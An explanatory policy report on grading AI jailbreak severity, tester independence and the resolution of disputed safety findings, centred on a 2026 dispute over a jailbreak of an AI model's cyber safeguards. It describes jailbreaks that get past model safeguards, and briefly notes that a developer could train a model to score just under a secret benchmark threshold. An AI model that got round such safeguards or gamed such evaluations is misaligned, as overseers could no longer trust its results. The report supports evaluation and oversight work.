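In June 2026 Anthropic and the government agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it mattered and had no common scale for judging it. CNAS proposed a scale on 26 June. Anthropic outlined another on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July. It was drafting this scale, meant for grading reports like Amazon's, with Amazon itself, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

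Anthropic modelled its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Whoever grades a jailbreak rates four things and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
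- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and prompting skill someone who already knows the method needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the method. A public method gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

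Graders score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Graders can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a grave new flaw in widely used software or would be worse when combined with another known jailbreak, but they can't lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes published examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because anyone can find it in a tutorial.

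CNAS also uses four criteria but gives no formula for combining them. "Universality" measures how widely a jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields. "Depth" measures whether it works for one answer, for a longer conversation or for an agent carrying out a long task. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting material is, and "diffusion" measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

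In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published version 1.0 of a third scale for grading AI jailbreaks. Graders score each of four criteria from 0 to 3. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had helped write it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

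| What the grader asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How long a task can the model complete? | No separate criterion | Depth | No separate criterion |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion | Ease of deployment |
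| How easily can others get the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

None of the scales has a separate criterion for whether criminals are already using a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber calls this a known weakness of CVSS and notes that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores for similar reasons. The newsletter also recommends that graders consider what a jailbroken model can reach, because the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

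The omission could have mattered in June. If officials did suspect that a group linked to China was using Amazon's method, they had a strong reason for urgency that none of the four CJS scores would have reflected, so they would have had to ask for a higher level on discretionary grounds.

### Amazon's report on both scales

The ratings below illustrate how each side could have graded Amazon's report on the day of the directive. Neither side supplied them.

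| Criterion | As Anthropic might rate it | As the government might rate it |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero. Weaker models gave the same results. | High. The method might also work on code where only a Mythos-level model succeeds. |
| CJS: breadth | Low. It found flaws and demonstrated one exploit. | Medium. It worked on many flaws in different programs. |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | Low. The researchers still had to do several steps by hand. | High. It required no special skill in prompting. |
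| CJS: discoverability | Low. Amazon had kept the method confidential. | Full marks. A customer could find it by accident. |
| **CJS level** | **CJS-0** | **Well above CJS-0** |
| CNAS: universality | A few requests in one field | Many requests in one field |
| CNAS: depth | Short exchanges | Several connected steps |
| CNAS: unlocks | Material already available elsewhere | Possibly severe harm that was out of reach before |
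| CNAS: diffusion | One team of researchers | Anyone with an account |

On the CJS scale, a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other ratings. Even if Anthropic and the government agreed on every other rating but disagreed about whether there was any capability gain, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's view of zero gain prevailed and would go through the full grading if the government's view did.

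The two sides could also have disagreed about discoverability, but only until 15 June, when Fortune (2026) published the method and described it as simple. After that, both would have had to give discoverability the maximum score. Anthropic's score would have risen from low to the maximum in three days without any change to the model.

Most of the disagreement on the CNAS scale is also about the corresponding criterion, "unlocks", but a low rating on it doesn't settle the matter. Officials could accept that Amazon's results were harmless and still point out that anyone could reproduce the method. CNAS would have the government base its response on the overall risk, from asking for a patch to limiting access to verified users or cutting off the public. A jailbreak that was easy to copy but unlocked little would probably justify a patch, which Anthropic did make.

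On the CNAS scale, UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would score higher than Amazon's on depth and unlocks but lower on diffusion. Anthropic nevertheless wrote on 30 June that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor", meaning they worked only on requests it had blocked as an extra precaution. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's system card, unless the company meant only the reports it received after the release.

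### If weaker models can do the same

Anthropic's rating of zero would depend on its argument that attackers could get the same help from weaker models.

Evidence from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, supports the idea that attackers who fail against one model can move to another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers report that they tried the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. They conclude that everyone's security therefore depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that people can reach.

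The argument works for the specific answers in Amazon's report, but a test on such easy flaws can't settle how to score the jailbreak as a whole. On flaws that every model can find, a jailbroken Fable 5 would do no better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which suggests a score of zero. It would also do as well as Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its top score for a jailbroken model that performs like one with no safeguards, so that comparison alone would suggest the top score. Only a test on harder code could show which score is right, and Anthropic hasn't described one.

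False alarms also complicate the comparison. Under Anthropic's draft, a model scores lower for capability gain when it produces many outputs and an expert has to pick out the useful ones. By the same reasoning, a weaker model that reports one real flaw among 50 false ones isn't equivalent to a stronger model that reports one among two. Anthropic wrote that the other models "could identify the same vulnerabilities", but didn't report how many false alarms they raised. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the time or expertise an attack requires, so two models that find the same flaw may differ if one takes a day and the other a minute.

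### A baseline that rises with every release

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of grading. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

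That seems right for Log4Shell, where defenders have had years to repair their systems. But the baseline can also rise because attackers have better tools, and in that case a lower score doesn't mean there is less danger. If five public models can already find a way into a hospital's network, a jailbreak that lets a sixth do it adds little danger, but the hospital is still less safe than it was when no model could.

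Small gains can also add up without anyone recording a large one. Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 days, and each new generation of models, once jailbroken, cuts the time needed by 20%. Each jailbreak looks like a modest improvement over the previous generation, but the attack takes 33 days after five generations and 11 days after ten.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the wider safety policies of twelve developers and found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time.

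Supporters of a moving baseline have two good replies. One is that developers use severity scores to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and it makes sense to start where a fix would take something away from attackers. The other is that progress also helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. The forum adds that a score of zero on its jailbreak scale doesn't mean a flaw is harmless or that developers should ignore it.

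These replies justify using a moving baseline to set priorities, but not to judge whether models as a whole are becoming more dangerous, which is closer to what a government wants to know. Graders could give a second score measured against the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. The industry hasn't settled on an approach. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of baseline an open question.

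### Who picks the comparison

Anthropic chose which models to compare with Fable 5. It tried eight on the exploit demonstration, and five of them were its own. If a developer's older models count as "already available", the developer can excuse a flaw in a new model by pointing out that it has already sold the same ability to the public. Comparisons with other companies' models are more convincing. Kimi K2.7 is probably the most useful comparison, because it comes from a Chinese company and the Commerce Department had no easy way to take it off the market.

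Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain why a developer might misjudge a reported flaw without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers like to advertise that their models have survived outside attacks, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They also grade reports by their own, often unpublished, standards, so one company may barely react to a flaw that another would put in its top category. Resilient Cyber thinks a grading scale that developers own will have the same credibility problem even if they publish it.

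In Anthropic's defence, Amazon chose the software flaws, so Anthropic couldn't have picked easy ones. Anthropic also named the models it had tried, most of which are public. Anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, though few people have one.

Another scale, used by the jailbreak bounty programme 0DIN, can score a jailbreak much higher if it also works on other models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10, with up to four points for how many developers and models a method affects. The other six depend on how well the method works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A method that works on all the models tested, from all five developers, gets the full four points, while one that works on only one model out of ten, from one developer out of five, gets 0.65 of the four.

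A jailbreak that works on every company's models scores higher with 0DIN but may score lower on Anthropic's scale, because each company can argue that attackers could get the same help from the others' models. 0DIN's approach makes more sense for a flaw that all the companies need to fix. Graders could keep companies from using the availability of other models as an excuse by counting only rival models that give the same help without a jailbreak, and by agreeing on the list of rivals before anyone reports a flaw.

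## Who may publish findings, and how independent the testers are

Few people can repeat a test of a frontier model, so most have to decide whether to trust the tester. A tester deserves more trust if it could publish an unwelcome result without losing its funding, its director or its access to models. No tester in this field is independent in all of these ways, and the US government's tester lost much of its independence in 2026.

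### Four tests of independence

Readers can judge a tester's independence by asking who funds it, who appoints and dismisses its head, who controls its access to models, and who can stop it from publishing.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | A typical independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | American taxpayers | British taxpayers | Donors or clients; developers often add free use of their models |
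| Who appoints and dismisses its head | The administration | The government | Its own board |
| Who controls its access | Developers, under voluntary agreements | Developers, under voluntary agreements | The developer, by contract |
| Who can stop publication | White House officials, according to press reports | Probably ministers | The developer, as far as the contract allows |

The two government institutes don't need a developer's money, but politicians can replace their directors. An assessor such as METR chooses its own leaders but may need a developer's approval to publish. Readers can therefore judge a finding partly by asking whom the opposite finding would have embarrassed. When UK AISI reports a flaw in an OpenAI model, we have little reason to suspect political pressure, because British ministers lose nothing if an American company looks bad. We would have more reason to suspect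 it if UK AISI praised a model that the British government had just bought.

UK AISI has close ties to the UK government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer presents these links as a source of influence, and they probably do help the institute get the government's attention. They also make it harder for the institute to publish findings that the prime minister doesn't want made public.

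### CAISI in 2026

| Date (2026) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 April | Collin Burns starts as director and loses the job within four days | Unnamed people; an unnamed Commerce official gives a milder version |
| May | The Commerce Department removes its announcement of three new testing agreements from its website | Press reports; unnamed people say the White House ordered it |
| By 9 June | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments | Unnamed people |
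| 20 July | The department confirms that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, is resigning | Named spokespeople |
| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Public, though reports give no exact date |
| By 8 November | Officials at the centre are asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

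It is reasonable to worry about a director who used to work for a company he would be testing, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for such moves. But the same worry would apply to OpenAI, and the Post's account mentions concern only about the company that was feuding with the administration. Whichever version is right, the next director knows that a director can lose the job within a week.

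Fall ran CAISI for three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also run CAISI until the department named a new director, which it expected to do within weeks. An unnamed official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

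The order to stop publishing damaged CAISI's independence more directly. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

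The halt sounded temporary, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, three months after officials said the order's testing framework was complete. It may not have stopped entirely. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that its guardrails didn't prevent it from attempting cyber attacks. If CAISI could publish only the faults of foreign models, readers would get too favourable an impression of American ones. But one evaluation doesn't show that this was the policy, and Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

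The halt also left Anthropic free to describe CAISI's work when CAISI apparently couldn't. If, on 30 June, three weeks after the reported order, CAISI had thought Anthropic was exaggerating CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, it would have had trouble saying so in public.

The same Wall Street Journal report says White House officials told CAISI to remove its May announcement of its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its testing was continuing, but the removal made it harder for the public to learn which companies had agreed to be tested.

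Members of both parties objected. In a letter his office published in June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify both directors' departures, the missing web page and the blocked reports, but the department doesn't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress.

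CAISI also has a small budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it counts another $5 million a year that CAISI gets from a government loan. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. A small budget limits how many of a developer's claims a tester can check, though it doesn't bias the tester.

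Critics of the reported line to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, and both could happen. CAISI badly needs influence, since Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision to restrict Fable 5, but a better-funded office that can't publish would help officials more than the public.

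### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The government has been just as secretive about the rules for testing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to publish the framework for early access to models. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

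Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. On 1 September the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is seeking the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the criteria for giving organisations early access, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court in a proposed order to require the records by 30 September, because new models were going through the process every few weeks.

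The science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the substance was blacked out. Marcus learned little except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had been part of the conversation.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. The letter covered all four defendants and withheld every page of the 30 records they had found:

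- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a covered model.

For the framework itself, the government relied on three of FOIA's exemptions, and each raises a difficulty:

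- **National security (Exemption 1).** This covers only properly classified information, and the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or may argue that it reveals something about the secret benchmark.
- **Another law (Exemption 3).** The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects information companies share about cyber threats, which is an awkward fit for rules that officials wrote themselves.
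- **Privileged advice (Exemption 5).** This mainly protects the government's internal discussions, but officials had already gone through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others.

The government has a better case for withholding the 28 messages. It says it got the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep from competitors. Thieves would also learn from a public list which organisations had a model that is unusually good at hacking.

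The description of those messages also helps clarify officials' role in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. If the government wrote to developers naming the partners it had cleared, officials did more than receive a list. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before both OpenAI's limited launch and the return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so it may have concerned either company.

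Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have followed. A ruling for Protect Democracy might lead to the release of seven pages of rules, but it wouldn't lead to the release of any test results, because the group didn't ask for them.

### How findings reach the public

UK AISI usually publishes its cyber results itself, and its reports can include details that a developer would have little reason to publish. For example, it disclosed its own router mistake in the Zero Energy test, so readers could discount the result. The institute still withholds some material, such as its biology results in 2024.

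A developer's system card can report unfavorable findings, as Anthropic's did with UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, but readers can't tell why a card omits something. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing or asked the companies to keep its findings private, or the companies may have left something out. CAISI could clear this up if it were free to publish.

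Independent assessors often have to show a developer their report before publishing it. This is sensible when the developer uses the review to correct factual errors or remove trade secrets and working attacks. An approval right is much stronger, because it lets the developer stop an accurate report that reveals nothing dangerous. METR accepted such a right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo has better terms in its current work at OpenAI, since it can tell readers how a removal affects what they can conclude.

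Letting developers block reports can mislead the public, even if developers seldom do it. Suppose assessors find a serious flaw in five of 20 assessments. Developers block four of those five reports, and two of the 15 clean ones for reasons of confidentiality. The public then sees 14 reports, only one of which describes a serious flaw, so the rate of serious flaws appears to be 7% when it is actually 25%.

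Announcing every assessment when it begins would help a lot. Readers in this example would know that six reports were missing, and would be right to wonder why, since four of the six had found a serious flaw. OpenAI publicly announced its four embedded assessments, so people will notice if Apollo's promised reports never appear.

### What secrecy protects

Testers should not publish a working universal jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. There are also good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions and the threshold could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

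Developers may also share more if they can rely on secrecy. A company might offer testers much less next time if a report revealed how it trains its models.

These are strong reasons to withhold prompts, exploit code, benchmark questions and trade secrets, but weaker reasons to withhold the rules for choosing trusted partners or the fact that a model finished a simulated attack in six of ten attempts. UK AISI publishes that kind of result about the same American models, so CAISI keeps little from attackers by not publishing, unless its own tests found something worse. The prospect of public reports also doesn't seem to have deterred every developer. According to the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence shows that the institute's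 reports were the reason.

### What publication makes possible

Testers make mistakes, and outsiders can catch those mistakes only if they know how the test worked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent made the booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If a government publishes only "passed" or "failed", or nothing, outsiders cannot spot this kind of flaw in the test.

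Other testers also need the information. Protect Democracy argues that outside evaluators studying the Hugging Face break-in can't know whether the government's review is looking for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. It also points out that OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published detailed accounts within about six weeks of the incident. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood and had some control over what they saw, but the accounts show that people can write usefully about a sensitive failure without waiting years.

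There is also a commercial argument, which should appeal to an administration that wants American AI to win. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators warned in a letter of 3 August that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. A hospital or foreign government that can't predict when Washington will restrict a model has a reason to choose one outside US control.

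### Delays, summaries and outside checks

Delaying publication works best for flaws in safeguards, which the developer can repair before the tester publishes. It works less well for a dangerous ability, because a model that can break into networks will still be able to do so in three months. Officials could use that time to warn banks and hospitals. But the tester needs a publication date fixed in advance, or a short delay can become indefinite, as CAISI's apparently did.

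A public summary could appear sooner. The five senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and testers could do the same. The public part might state which version they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts they made, what they concluded and what kind of material they left out. Readers still couldn't check the details Kapoor worries about, so someone outside the testing team would need to read the annex. Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide for a public summary or an outside reader. Hickok notes that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

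The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed an outside check. Under the order, the head of the NSA both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, recommends two changes:

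1. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
2. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

The second proposal would cost little and reveal no secrets. Companies that failed to get early access could see what they had to change, and favouritism would be easier to spot. The first would add some time and expense, but the centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They could probably catch a technical error in the benchmark, but would be less able to resist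 a decision that the department's leaders badly wanted.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while the government kept the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A board is a useful recipient because it can overrule managers who ignore a flaw. But it also has a duty to the company's shareholders, so it may prefer to keep the flaw private.

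Congress could protect CAISI more directly. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, Transformer reports. That would make CAISI harder to abolish. To prevent another halt like the one in June, the law would also have to let the director publish unclassified findings without White House approval and limit the grounds for dismissing a director who did.

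## Who can settle a disputed finding

When a developer rejects a finding, someone has to decide whether it is true, how severe the flaw is and what to do about it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued about all three at once, and the deal that put Fable 5 back on sale settled only what to do. Technical experts can settle whether a finding is true, and most of the question of severity if someone has already chosen a scale, but they have no authority to decide what a company may sell.

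### Three decisions

A finding is true if the attack does what the tester claims, on the version the tester used, about as often as the tester says. Any competent team with the right access can check this. The only value judgement is how much evidence to demand. A team that insists on near certainty will leave some real flaws unconfirmed, and that matters more when a flaw helps people attack hospitals than when it makes a model swear. The team can mostly avoid that judgement by reporting a success rate and its uncertainty, and letting others decide how much risk to accept.

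Experts can measure part of a flaw's severity, such as how much a jailbreak helps a novice or how many kinds of request it works on. But no experiment shows whether a flaw that helps thousands of people slightly is worse than one that helps ten people a lot. Someone has to decide how to weigh the number of people helped against how much each is helped, preferably before a dispute starts, because experts who decide this during a dispute are making policy.

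How to respond to a flaw depends on who would bear the losses. Suppose experts estimate that a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage during the month it takes to repair, an expected loss of $200 million. Withdrawing the model for that month would cost its customers $300 million. On those figures, the model should stay on sale. But if the damage would fall on hospitals that never bought the model, a government could reasonably withdraw it to protect them. More testing can't settle that choice, so it should be made by people whom voters or courts can hold to account.

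Officials who want to restrict a model have a reason to push for a high severity grade, and a developer has a reason to push for a low one. The experts should therefore put their conclusions in writing before anyone chooses a response.

### The developer

The case for letting the developer decide has three premises:

1. The developer has the logs, the exact version of the model and the staff who built the safeguards.
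2. It can repair the model quickly without anyone's permission.
3. It loses customers if its model causes harm, so it has a reason to get the answer right.

The last premise is the weak one, because a bank that loses money to hackers using a jailbroken model may never have been the developer's customer, while admitting to a serious flaw embarrasses the developer immediately.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the developer should still grade a reported flaw first. If the researcher disagreed with the grade, an independent expert would apply the developer's own published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve each override, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. These statistics would expose a company that habitually graded flaws too low. The proposal would help less in a single urgent case, because the statistics might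 come out months later and the developer would still make the final decision.

In their proposal for audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest a better limit on the developer's role. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. Under that rule, Anthropic could point out that a screenshot came from the wrong model, but it couldn't decide that the remaining screenshots were harmless.

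### The executive branch

The executive branch looks like the right place to make an urgent decision that needs secret information and a democratic mandate. Its officials may know things that neither the tester nor the developer knows, such as whether a foreign intelligence service is already using a jailbreak. They can act within a day, and they work for an elected president.

The objection to letting an agency settle the dispute is that the same officials can investigate the finding, judge it and punish the developer. The problem is worse under export controls because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A developer that thinks the finding is false has to persuade the officials who have already acted on it.

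The CNAS proposal of June 2026 offers a partial answer, which is to separate the diagnosis from the response. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to:

1. take in reports of new jailbreaks
2. reproduce each attack and its variants
3. try it on other companies' models
4. grade its severity
5. share the results across the government
6. authorise publication in a way that limits the security risk.

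The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

In June, the agencies could have used this process to try Amazon's method on harder code and to check Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. CNAS sensibly wants the process to inform the decision and the government to make it.

A developer that disagrees with the grade has little recourse under the proposal, which sets no deadlines, provides no hearing, and doesn't specify what happens if CAISI and the NSA reach different conclusions. Both agencies answer to the president, and White House officials have reportedly already stopped CAISI from publishing. The government could easily fix part of this by giving the developer a written summary of the evidence and a few days to reply.

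### A second tester

Scientists usually settle whether a result is real by asking someone else to repeat the experiment. The argument for settling disputed findings this way is that a real jailbreak should work for anyone who follows the written steps, a tester with nothing to gain has little reason to distort the result, and repeating the test takes days and needs no new law.

A failed attempt to reproduce a finding is hard to interpret because the second team may have missed a step or the developer may have changed the model. The developer also controls access, so it can choose a friendly tester or refuse to admit any.

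Developers and testers can reduce both problems by agreeing on terms before a dispute arises. The developer would keep a copy of the version named in any serious report. The first tester would demonstrate the attack to the second, and they would agree in advance on the number of attempts and the definition of success. The second tester would come from a list both sides had already accepted.

UK AISI would be a good candidate to settle disputes between an American developer and the American government because it works for neither, but it would need a firmer right of access than it has now.

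With such terms in place, a second tester is the best judge of whether a finding is true. It can also take the measurements needed to grade the finding's severity, but it has no special right to decide how to respond.

### A standing panel

A permanent panel has an advantage over a tester chosen for a single dispute. Its members are appointed before anyone knows which company's case they will hear, so neither side can pick a sympathetic judge. Together they can cover biology, hacking and statistics. If they grade many cases, similar flaws should also get similar grades.

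Critics usually object that part-time experts work slowly and that many of the best have ties to developers. The European Union has tried to address both problems with its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission says the panel has recruited 60 experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms and publish their interests. During a term, they can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't cover earlier jobs, so someone could join the panel soon after leaving a developer, although their published interests should include that job.

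The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives.

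If the panel wants the developer's records before it votes, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office has another two weeks to decide whether to pursue it. The regulation doesn't require the panel to hear the developer before voting.

These rules make sense for raising an alarm but not for judging a dispute. An alert doesn't bind the developer, and the AI Office only has to consider it. A panel to settle disputes would need a few members on call, the right to order a repeat test and a duty to hear both sides.

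### A regulator whose decisions courts can review

The case for a regulator is mainly about power and restraint:

1. It can compel a developer to provide access, so a dispute doesn't stall when the developer refuses.
2. It has to give reasons and hear the developer.
3. A court can overturn its decision, which gives it a reason to check the evidence carefully.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the role of settling disputed findings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing force. The AI Office can request documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and ask for changes under Article 93. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice.

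The EU's AI Office can test a model when documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test and can ask for source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* goes much further than any voluntary agreement described so far. Access may include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the test.

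When choosing experts, the Commission must consider the experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object in writing to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This keeps developers from using objections to delay a test, but it also leaves some doubtful experts in place.

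The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can request, ranging from better compliance to withdrawing the model. Oddly, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but the text sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's commitments legally binding. Nobody did this with the promises Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back.

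Article 94 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives AI developers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product rules, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand, whereas Anthropic, by one account, had 90 minutes. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

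The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" infringement, meaning one that appears likely at first sight. A jailbreak alone may not qualify, since a developer can comply with the Act and still have a flaw in its safeguards.

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access to its model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes.

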